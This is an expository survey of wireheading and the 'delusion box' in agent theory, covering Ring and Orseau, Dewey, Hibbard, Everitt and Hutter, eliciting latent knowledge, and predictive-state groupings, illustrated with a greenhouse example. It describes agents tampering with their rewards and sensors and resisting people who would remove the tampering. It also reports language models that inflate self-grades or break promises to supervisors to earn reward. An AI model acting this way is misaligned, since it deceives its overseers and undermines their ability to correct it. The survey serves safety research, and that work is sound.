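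Africa and Ting prove a related result for an agent that already knows how to tamper with its observations. They assume that the tampering action is available in every state and always produces an expected reward of 1, while every honest action produces at most some lower amount *r*<sub>task</sub>. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, always tampering earns it 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could earn. If it works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best, it earns at most *r*<sub>task</sub> + γ/(1 − γ). The honest step therefore lowers its total by at least 1 − *r*<sub>task</sub>, whatever the value of γ.

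The argument depends largely on the assumption that tampering is always available. Under that assumption, nothing the agent does now can affect its ability to tamper later, so it has no reason to look after anything in the world first.

The reward-seeking agent need not be deluded by the delusion box, because it only has to rewrite the reward and can let the other information through. If its observations included a camera feed from the greenhouse, it could watch the tomatoes die while receiving full reward. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The agent also differs from the users in Nozick's later version of the experience machine, who forget that they entered.

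### A goal built into the agent

This result may be due to the reward, which comes from outside the agent and so is open to interference. Ring and Orseau's second agent has no reward signal. Its goal is part of its own utility function, which the box cannot alter. The utility is 1 at the step when the agent achieves its goal and 0 at every other step. The agent can achieve the goal only once, and each step of delay halves its value.

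The agent is vulnerable to the box because its utility function measures success from observations alone. Let *k* be the length of the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let *l* be the number of steps the agent would need to achieve it without the box. Programming the box to produce that series has a value of at least *P* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, while achieving the goal without the box has a value of at most 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *P* exceeds 2<sup>*k*−*l*</sup>.

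Suppose the goal is to see three "good" readings in a row, and the greenhouse needs five days of repairs before the first one. Then *k* is 3, *l* is 8 and the threshold is 1/32, so the agent will use the box even if it is only 4% sure the box exists. The argument depends on the honest route being slower. If the agent could get three true readings just as quickly, the threshold would be 1, and the argument would give it no reason to cheat.

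Unlike the reward-seeker, this agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer see the greenhouse. Its utility function stays as its designers wrote it and still assigns 1 to three "good" readings. So if a utility function depends only on observations, fixing it in advance doesn't ensure that the agent pursues outcomes in the world.

### Changing the evaluator and changing its input

An agent can raise its score either by changing the evaluator, which turns observations into a score, or by changing what the evaluator receives. AIXI's reward comes from the environment, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, so its evaluator is outside the agent. If a scoring device wired to the greenhouse gauge sends the agent 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", an agent that wants high scores could rewire the device to send 1 for everything. It predicts that it will then receive 1 at every step, so it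 rewires the device.

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, the "observation-utility" agent. Its designers give it a utility function over histories of actions and observations, which it uses to score each future it predicts. Suppose this agent considers rewriting its function so that "bad" readings count as 1. It predicts a future full of "bad" readings and scores that future with its current function, which gives 0. The agent has no reason to make the change, even though it would be satisfied afterward, because it chooses using its current function.

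Dewey's design protects the evaluator from the agent, but not the evaluator's input. If the agent considers putting a box on the gauge, it predicts a future full of "good" readings, and its current utility function scores that future highly. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is an observation-utility agent that fails in this way.

Dewey's utility functions can depend on actions as well as observations, so the designer of the greenhouse agent could give no credit for "good" readings that come after the agent has fitted a box. This repair works in an example with two boxes, but in general the designer would have to recognize every action that could falsify a reading, including actions that only the agent has thought of. The rule would also miss false readings that the agent did nothing to cause. To cover those, the utility function needs some way to assess whether the tomatoes are alive.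 Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

### Seeking predictions and seeking knowledge

The other two agents aim only to predict the world or learn about it. The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that it would use the box to make its observations easy to predict.

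The argument depends on how many mistakes an ideal predictor makes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true environment had a prior probability of *p*, the predictor makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> *p* mistakes before finding it. Suppose that all the environments containing a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 1/16, and that the true one has a prior probability of 1/2<sup>100</sup>. The agent might then make about 100 mistakes in learning to predict the true environment, but only about four in learning that it has a box. Once it is convinced that it has one, it can have the box output a row of zeros and never be wrong again, but it will learn nothing more about the world outside.

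The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim of finding observations that rule out as many environments as possible. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior probability of the environments that its history *h* has not ruled out, and only its utility *m* steps ahead counts.

A program in the box cannot supply such observations. With the numbers above, an agent that keeps using the box can learn that its environment contains one, which leaves environments with a total probability of 1/16. After that, its own program determines everything it sees, so it cannot rule out any more environments. If it looked at the inner environment instead, it could reduce the total towards 1/2<sup>100</sup>. It therefore does better to leave the box alone most of the time.

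Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions. Although it has this knowledge, its utility still measures how much its history would rule out for someone who started from the prior. They expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still try the box occasionally.

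Strictly speaking, neither of these agents is an observation valuer, because the utility of the same observations depends on the actions that led to them. A row of zeros is predictable if the agent told the box to produce it, but could be very surprising otherwise. This dependence alone doesn't keep an agent out of the box, since the prediction-seeker still uses the box. An agent can use the box to give itself rewards and predictable sequences, but not new information about the inner environment.

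Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. This is a strange recommendation for anyone who wants an agent to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking gardener would resist the box, but it would have no reason to keep the tomatoes alive, and might learn more by switching off the heater. The result shows that a utility function can avoid the delusion box without referring to hidden states, though it doesn't provide a way to make an agent care about the tomatoes.

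### Agents that can lose the box

So far nothing in the environment could harm the agents. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, so the environment can now harm an agent that relies on the box.

They compare the four agents with a fifth whose only aim is to survive: its utility is 1 while its original program is running and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, they show that the best possible reward-seeker behaves exactly like this survival agent. The case allows only two programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to produce a reward of 0. The true reward can also reach the agent as ordinary information, so using the box hides nothing from it. While its program is intact, the reward-seeker gives itself a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment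 replaces the program with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The two agents therefore have the same utility function.

Ring and Orseau think this applies more generally and expect real reward-seekers to act like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". How far this holds depends on what the replacement program would do. If it also set the reward to 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist the change. But people who discover that an agent has been giving itself rewards would probably want to stop it, in which case the simpleton is a fair model of the replacement the agent expects.

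An agent that has found the box can therefore still take a close interest in the world. In the greenhouse, it would be indifferent to the tomatoes but concerned about a gardener who might take the box away. Africa and Ting assume in their proof that tampering is always available. That assumption no longer holds here, and protecting the ability to tamper can become the agent's main task.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder time, because they cannot watch for threats while using the box to replace their observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might also pursue its goal without the box if that were less dangerous. A prediction-seeker has to choose between observing the real world, which will cause some wrong predictions, and staying blind to danger.

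Caring about survival can also limit what an agent learns. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

The knowledge-seeker must protect its program too, because it needs the program to choose informative actions. But its goal also requires it to keep finding things it didn't expect, so Ring and Orseau argue that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent.

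### Do trained systems value their reward?

These results are about agents defined to maximize a given utility function. Engineers usually train AI systems instead, and a system trained with rewards need not have a utility function that depends on reward.

An early experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, gave simple learning agents something close to a delusion box. In a small simulated garden, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. Stepping onto one square makes all of them look watered without watering any. The two learning algorithms tested earned high rewards this way but did badly at the actual watering.

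But those agents might simply have learned to walk to a square. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, which doesn't require the system to want reward or even to have a concept of it. Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will end up maximizing its reward generally assume that it keeps trying every action. A person can avoid an addictive drug because they foresee what it would do to them, and a system that understood the delusion box might avoid it for the same reason.

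Language models that set their own reward can face strong pressure to inflate it. Africa and Ting trained two small models on arithmetic, judging film reviews and summarizing news. In one condition, the models graded their own answers and the grade was their reward. In another, they still graded themselves, but an outside measure determined the reward. On summaries, self-grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first condition and by about 0.55 in the second. The models were therefore overconfident even when their grades didn't affect their reward, and much more so when they did. This result is still compatible with Turner's argument, because a model could learn to write high grades without any notion of reward.

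In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let another small model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, but did not directly reward it for giving high ratings. The 60 training runs produced varied results, from claims of human-like feelings to word salad, and some models learned to say in their answers that they deserved full marks. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested more directly whether models act on beliefs about reward. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

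The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. It may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

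A model that tries to please its grader also might not use a delusion box. It could want approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues didn't try to distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. They also didn't give the model a chance to rewrite its reward.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what will earn reward is one such strategy because it helps almost everywhere, whereas walking to a particular square helps in one garden. If the prediction is right,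 Turner's reply applies better to the gridworld agents than to systems trained on a wide range of tasks.

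## Computing utility from a learned world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed a design meant to keep agents out of the delusion box. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations, then computes its utility from that model.

Hibbard arrived at this by considering his own motives. His dogs were out of sight and silent, but his mental model of the house made him confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness, so he would try to avoid any delusion that made that model false. A film on television also gives him false observations, but he knows that it is a film, so it changes only his model of a make-believe world.

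### From a history to a utility

The agent first chooses a world model from among programs that keep an internal state and produce observations in response to actions, with some randomness. Given the history *h* of its actions and observations, it chooses the program *q* for which P(*h* | *q*) × 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup> is largest, where |*q*| is the program's length. It therefore prefers short programs that make its history likely.

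The second task is to compute utility from the hidden states of *q*. Let *z* be one possible history of those states, and let *u*<sub>q</sub>(*h*, *z*) be the utility of that hidden history together with the visible one. The agent doesn't know which hidden history occurred, so it takes the expected utility, given everything it has done and observed:

*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*<sub>q</sub>(*h*, *z*)

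Suppose the greenhouse agent works this way, with a utility of 1 for each step in which the greenhouse is in good condition and 0 for any other step. If it fits a box, it will observe "good" readings, but its history will also include fitting the box. Its model will therefore assign probability 1 to hidden histories in which the greenhouse is in bad condition, so *u*(*h*) will be 0. Attempting a repair has an expected utility of 0.9 per step, so the agent does that instead.

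The left side of the formula is still a function of actions and observations alone, and Wyeth and Hutter count Hibbard's proposal among the special cases of their general utility functions over histories. The design is distinctive in how the agent computes utility from the history. Hibbard stresses that the history must include actions. An agent that ignored its own actions couldn't account for having blinded itself.

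### An agent that leaves its box off

The environment in Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. The agent receives two observations, *o* and *p*, and controls four switches, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Switch *b* turns on a delusion box, and *c* and *d* then determine what the agent observes.

| Variable | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| *s* | With probability 0.99, true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise; with probability 0.01, the reverse |
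| *r* | The previous *s* |
| *v* | The previous *r* |
| *o* | *s* if *b* is off, *c* if *b* is on |
| *p* | *v* if *b* is off, *d* if *b* is on |

The agent gets a utility of 1 when switch *a* matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. Its designers have to use a description like this because the agent has no model yet when they write the utility function. For a long training period, the agent pursues a different utility function, which rewards it for learning how its environment works.

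With *b* off, the observations usually run through a cycle of seven steps. The pair *o* true, *p* false occurs twice in the cycle, followed once by both observations being false and once by both being true. The environment must therefore contain something besides the two variables the agent can see. If the agent switches *b* on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so the environment stores the position in the cycle, rather than the observations. Hibbard argues, without a full proof, that an agent with enough training is overwhelmingly likely to learn the correct rules. The description in its utility function then matches *r*.

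The agent now has to guess *r* at every step. With the box off, it can guess correctly every time, because *r* is always the previous *s*, which it has just observed. If it keeps the box on, it has to rely on its memory of the cycle, which becomes less reliable because there is a 1% chance of a reversal at each step. Hibbard's rules imply that its best guess is right about 96% of the time at the seventh step with the box on, 72% at the 70th and 51% at the 350th. Even a single step with the box on lowers its chance of being right at the next step from 1 to 0.99. The agent values *o* and *p* only as evidence about *r*, so it gains nothing from the box to offset this loss and leaves *b* off.

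In Hibbard's second example, the agent tries to predict a variable that it can observe directly. The variable can change at random on every fourth step and otherwise stays the same, so an agent that watches it can score 0.875 on average. With the delusion box on, the average falls to 0.5. The design therefore works whether or not the agent can directly observe the variable it cares about.

### The limits of the example

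Hibbard's argument depends on the 1% chance of a reversal. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned the rules and the current state could predict the cycle indefinitely. It would keep matching *r* with the box on, so it would have no reason to keep observing. It would have no reason to use the box either, and the box would do no harm while the agent's model was correct. But with the box on, the agent would never discover a mistake in its model.

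The designers' description may also fail to match anything in the learned model. If the model had no unobserved variable, or had two, "the environment variable that is not observed" would not pick out a single variable. Hibbard accepts that his method can't work in an arbitrary environment, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers can safely assume that people, buildings and illnesses exist, and can describe them with text, images and recordings. His example is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. He assumes that some algorithm can find John Smith's health among the model's variables, but doesn't explain how it would do so.

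Hibbard also doesn't discuss how briefly *r* is hidden. At the next step *r* becomes *v*, which the agent observes as *p* if the box is off. His utility function therefore gives 1 when *a* matches the value *p* would have one step later if the box were off. This value is what the agent would observe under an action it might not take, so a predictive valuer could have the same utility function and would leave the box off for the same reason. Each of the eight possible combinations of *s*, *r* and *v* leads to different predictions. The example shows that an agent can care about something it isn't observing, but not that its utility can differ between states that predict the same observations.

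To test that, the environment would need a fourth variable, *w*, that never affected the other three. A designer could easily write a utility function that rewards matching *w*, but Hibbard's agent would be unlikely to learn that *w* exists. A program that includes *w* is longer than the same program without it and fits the history no better, so the agent would choose the one without *w*. The exception is if leaving *w* out made the program longer, which might happen if one simple law governed both the places the agent can observe and places it never could.

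### Reward as evidence about what to want

Some goals have no known suitable description. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that "make humans happy" is hard to define, and that designers may not understand a neural network's internal states well enough to assign utilities to them. A reward signal avoids both problems, because someone can give a reward whenever they like what they see. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and tries to maximize that function rather than the reward itself.

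This change is not enough to stop the agent from tampering. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess-playing agent that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss. It has two hypotheses about what its users want:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users want the agent to win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Users want the agent to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

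Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to output 1 whatever happens. A loss earns a reward of 1 only under the second hypothesis, so the agent would conclude that its users wanted it to lose and that it had done very well. It predicts this in advance and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind always assigns its actions the same values as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

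Their solution is to let the agent take an action only if two predictions of its reward agree in every state the action could lead to. One prediction is based on what its sensor will report, and the other on what its hypotheses about utility imply for that state. The predictions agree for a loss that the sensor reports accurately. For a loss with a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its hypotheses give that reward a probability of only 1/3.

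Under this rule the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about utility in any particular direction, although the reward it then receives may well change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in the fridge, where deciding to look gives you no evidence about whether there is milk, but seeing milk does. They prove that the value of a permitted action is the average utility of its results under the agent's current beliefs. A loss is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

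The designers don't need to list the ways of tampering, as they would if they denied credit for any reading that follows a suspicious action. In a simulation with 20 states, a reward-seeker always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with honest sensors. But the theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires the agent's two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. Some tampering can also pass the test by accident, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in a neutral position, but this does no harm because the honest reward would also have been 0.

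An appendix to the paper identifies a problem for Hibbard's design too. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a utility function over the whole state can still give the highest value to a rigged sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility ignores the part of the state that describes the delusion. They also remark in a footnote that a reward-seeker would enter Nozick's experience machine, but an agent with utilities over states would not. By their own argument, the claim about the second agent holds only if its utilities depend on the right part of the state.

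### Tampering with the input to a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same danger for agents that act over many steps. A 2019 version of the paper contains most of the argument. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It sees only nearby squares. By visiting a particular square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped over part of a camera lens. The best way to earn reward is to fill its view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. Since the fake diamonds also hide the way there, the agent would do well to memorize the route first.

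They reason about such cases with diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have a reason to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. When reward depends on observations, a chain leads from the action to the tape to the observation to the reward. In Hibbard's design, reward depends on the state of the grid, so the last arrow is missing, and the observation can affect reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent's only reason to influence its observations is then to make them more informative.

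The agent might still tamper with its own beliefs. The 2019 version compares this to Nozick's machine, since an agent that convinced itself that the goal area was full of diamonds would seem to have everything it wanted. The agent should deceive itself if it scores plans by how many diamonds it will later believe there are, but it gains nothing by doing so if it uses its present beliefs to predict how many there will be, as Everitt and colleagues' agents do. Hibbard's formula scores a future by the beliefs the agent would hold then, but this makes no difference as long as the agent remembers its whole history, because its present belief is the average of the beliefs it expects to have.

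Recent experiments confirm that the incentive to tamper can be strong when reward doesn't depend on the state of the world. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with bounded, homeostatic rewards, which encourage an agent to keep some quantity near a target instead of increasing it without limit. The agents solved DoorKey, a grid puzzle, in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of the same 80 when they also had an action for tampering. On a second puzzle, adding that action reduced the number of solved runs from 20 out of 20 to none. Bounding an agent's reward doesn't appear to be a substitute for changing what the reward depends on.

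Everitt and colleagues admit that their solution relies on strong assumptions. The reward must depend on the agent's beliefs about diamonds, not about pictures of diamonds, and the agent's internal representation may not clearly separate the two kinds of belief.

### Identifying a goal among the causes of sense data

In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this problem with an AI that learns about strawberries through a webcam. A teacher holds up various objects and says which are strawberries. The teacher's labels refer to the objects that caused the images, but the AI receives only pixels and labels, so it could learn that certain patterns of pixels are strawberries. It could then achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

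As long as the teacher uses real strawberries, the two interpretations agree on every example. The teacher could also hold up a photograph and label it "not a strawberry", but this rules out only the fakes the teacher thought to include. Arbital therefore poses the challenge of exhibiting an algorithm that learns a goal from examples, is able to fool its own senses, and still pursues the real version of the goal. Hibbard's agents don't meet this challenge, because they receive their goal as a description in words instead of learning it from examples.

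An informal forum post, *Half-baked idea*, suggests one way to favour the real version. An AI that watches animals through a camera could look for the world model containing the most objects that move like the animals on the screen. Many such objects never appear on the screen, so a model of the room and its surroundings should contain more of them than a model of the screen alone. Commenters replied that the AI might find the same properties in atoms or single cells, and that the proposal leaves too much work to whoever writes the list of properties. The discussion also includes the question of whether Hibbard's account of specifications just ignores the main problem. That seems a fair description of Hibbard's paper, which assumes a solution and examines what would follow.

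*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which the AI understands the situation better than its teachers do. The AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge how good the predicted video looks. The AI then carries out the sequence with the best-looking video. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in the vault.

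If the AI's predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its internal states must in some sense represent the tampering. So Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a second part of the system that reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A reliable reporter would connect a human concept to the right variables in a learned model, a job that Hibbard left to an unspecified algorithm.

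The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations that people understand completely and reward correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator can find the diamond's position and check whether it lies inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but when a theft leaves the video looking normal, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training data contain even one human mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

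More cameras would make the theft harder to hide, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But a more capable AI might find plans that fool all the cameras at once, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### What recent work has added

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems. The theorems cover training methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour and have no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, then every system that performs optimally both in training and under any change of circumstances will report the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. If the feedback is perfect during training but would contain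 mistakes in some other situation, the method may produce an honest system, but nothing in the training rules out one that simulates the evaluator.

The result for perfect feedback follows almost directly from the two systems behaving identically in training. It is useful because it shows which assumption a solution would have to reject. For instance, a method might inspect the AI's internal workings, or favour one kind of reporter for some reason other than its answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They note that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

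All of these proposals require the agent's model to contain the variable that people care about. One theorem gives some reason to expect this of a sufficiently capable agent. Levine describes a setting in which researchers change parts of an agent's environment, or hide some of its observations, and record how it responds. If the agent's choices stay close to optimal under every such change, they determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The model becomes exact as the choices become optimal. For example, if a hidden condition determines which of two treatments cures a patient, an agent that keeps choosing well must be tracking that condition. However, the researchers must already know the agent's utility function, and the theorem covers only variables that affect that utility.

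Existing agents can do well without an accurate model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three leading systems that learn world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. They gave each model a series of actions, had it predict its own internal states many steps ahead, and compared these predictions with the states it inferred from the real observations. None of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully, and some earned high rewards although their predictions failed within a few steps. When the researchers removed the reward-trained parts of TD-MPC2 and let it plan with its world model alone, its performance when working from camera images dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

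Hibbard acknowledged in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his design needs an accurate model, but he thought that inaccurate models would cause simpler disasters before self-delusion became a problem. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot themselves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's results suggest that errors can be harder to notice. An agent can perform its task well while its model represents the world badly, and a utility function computed from that model would inherit the errors.

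## Grouping world states by what they predict

A model's predictions are easier to check than its hidden states, because an agent can compare the predictions with what it later observes. A designer might therefore define utility over what the model's states predict and ignore what they are made of. States with the same predictions then count as one state, and the agent is a predictive valuer. In the greenhouse, such an agent can refuse the removable box, but it will accept the sealed one.

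### Tests and minimal predictive states

Write a test as *t* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> and its probability in state *s* as P(*t* | *s*). States *s* and *s*′ are predictively equivalent when

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t* | *s*′) for every test *t*.

The definition also works for histories. After history *h*, an agent with belief *b* about its present state gives a test *t* the probability Σ<sub>s</sub> *b*(*s*) × P(*t* | *s*). Two histories are equivalent if they give every test the same probability. A *minimal predictive state* is a class of equivalent states or histories, and it keeps only the information that matters for prediction.

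In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed describing a system only by its test probabilities, without hidden states. They regard each test as an experiment on the system, and write that if we knew every outcome, "we would know everything there is to know about the system". An agent that values world states would disagree, because it could know the outcome of every test and still want to know whether the tomatoes were alive.

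Their example is a row of five positions. A "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and a "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets a system that is already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The probability is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue.

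An agent can track this system with only two tests. The first is to reset and see a 1, and the second is to float once, then reset and see a 1. Their probabilities are 1 and 0.5 at the start, 0.5 and 0.5 after one float, and 0.5 and 0.375 after two. Each pair determines the next, so the agent can predict perfectly without representing a position.

There are infinitely many tests, but two states can be compared without checking them all. Littman and colleagues prove that a system with *n* hidden states has some set of at most *n* tests, none longer than *n* steps, from which every other test's probability can be calculated as a fixed weighted sum. If two states agree on the tests in this set, they agree on every test.

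### Grouping histories by their futures

Physicists developed a similar idea to describe structure in random processes. In *computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities to all possible futures. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes how to picture these groups forming. The first step groups all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation. Later steps subdivide those groups by the probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this process.

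Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping pasts predicts the future better than the causal states. Any grouping that predicts equally well must be a subdivision of them, apart from pasts that have probability zero, because mixing pasts with different futures always adds uncertainty. For example, if an agent grouped D with G and thought them equally likely, it would give even odds to two possible readings after an attempt to remove a box, which is one bit of uncertainty. It would have no uncertainty about that reading if it kept D and G apart.

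Separating G from L, by contrast, doesn't improve any prediction and uses memory. The causal states are the grouping that predicts perfectly with the least memory, and they record, in Shalizi and Crutchfield's phrase, "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". This is a good standard for a predictor, but it gives no reason to think that an agent should want only what improves its predictions.

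Their processes also contain no actions, because the observer only watches. In the greenhouse, the gauge reads "good" in G, D and L until someone touches the box, so a grouping based on watching alone would put the removable illusion in the same group as reality. The groups therefore have to account for what the agent could do. Zhang and colleagues (2019) define causal states for joint histories of actions and observations, and approximate them with neural networks trained to predict the next observation.

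### An algorithm for finding the groups

If a world model lists its hidden states, a simple procedure will group them:

1. Put states together if they show the same observation.
2. Split a group if some action sends its members to different groups.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing splits.

Each round either adds a group or ends the procedure, so a model with *n* states needs at most *n* rounds. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) adapted methods of this kind from the theory of automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of states, to models that involve chance. In these models, the second step has to compare the probabilities of reaching each group.

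When chance is involved, the procedure can separate states that no test can distinguish. Suppose the gauge will read "good" today and tomorrow, then either "good" forever or "bad" forever, with equal probability. In one state, the heater may develop a fault tonight that takes a day to show. In another, it may develop a fault tomorrow night that shows immediately. If no action affects the heater, every test has the same probability in both states.

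The procedure still separates the two states. By tomorrow, the first will lead either to a state that is certain to go bad or to one that is certain to stay good, while the second will lead to a state with even odds of either. These three later states predict different readings for the following day, so they belong to different groups. Since the two original states lead to different groups, they must be in different groups too.

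Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use an example with the same structure to prove that the finer grouping, called *bisimulation*, can separate states that produce the same sequences. They also show that this difference disappears when we group beliefs instead of states and require equivalent beliefs to stay equivalent after each action and observation. In the heater example, an agent that starts in the first state won't know tomorrow whether the fault has developed, so its belief will give even odds for the next reading, as it would if the agent had started in the second state.

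This matters when a designer uses the procedure to write a utility function. An agent that assigned different utilities to the two heater states would not be a predictive valuer, because it would care when the fault developed even though no test could reveal that.

### The greenhouse solved

No published source analyzes the greenhouse, so this calculation from the definitions is original. The gauge reads "bad" in B and "good" in the other three states, so the first grouping is {B} and {G, D, L}. Waiting leaves every state unchanged, so it splits no group. Trying to remove a box sends D to B but leaves G and L unchanged, so D gets its own group. Another round splits nothing further, so the minimal predictive states are {B}, {D} and {G, L}. Nothing happens by chance after the agent's first choice, so in this case the procedure gives exactly the groups that the tests require.

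*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) arranges test probabilities in a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each test. In the greenhouse, each row can stand for a state, and the probabilities of three tests determine those of all the others.

| State | Wait, see "good" | Wait, see "bad" | Try to remove, see "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 1 |
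| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for G and L are identical. Any longer test also has the same probability in both, since that probability is a weighted sum of these three.

Each valuer has a utility per step. The observation valuer gets 1 for each "good" reading and waits after making its choice. The predictive valuer assigns 1 to G, so it must also assign 1 to L, and it assigns 0 to B and D. The world-state valuer assigns 1 to G and 0 to everything else. Repair succeeds with probability 0.9, and each box always works.

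| Valuer | Repair | Removable box | Sealed box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation valuer | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Either box |
| Predictive valuer | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Sealed box |
| World-state valuer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Repair |

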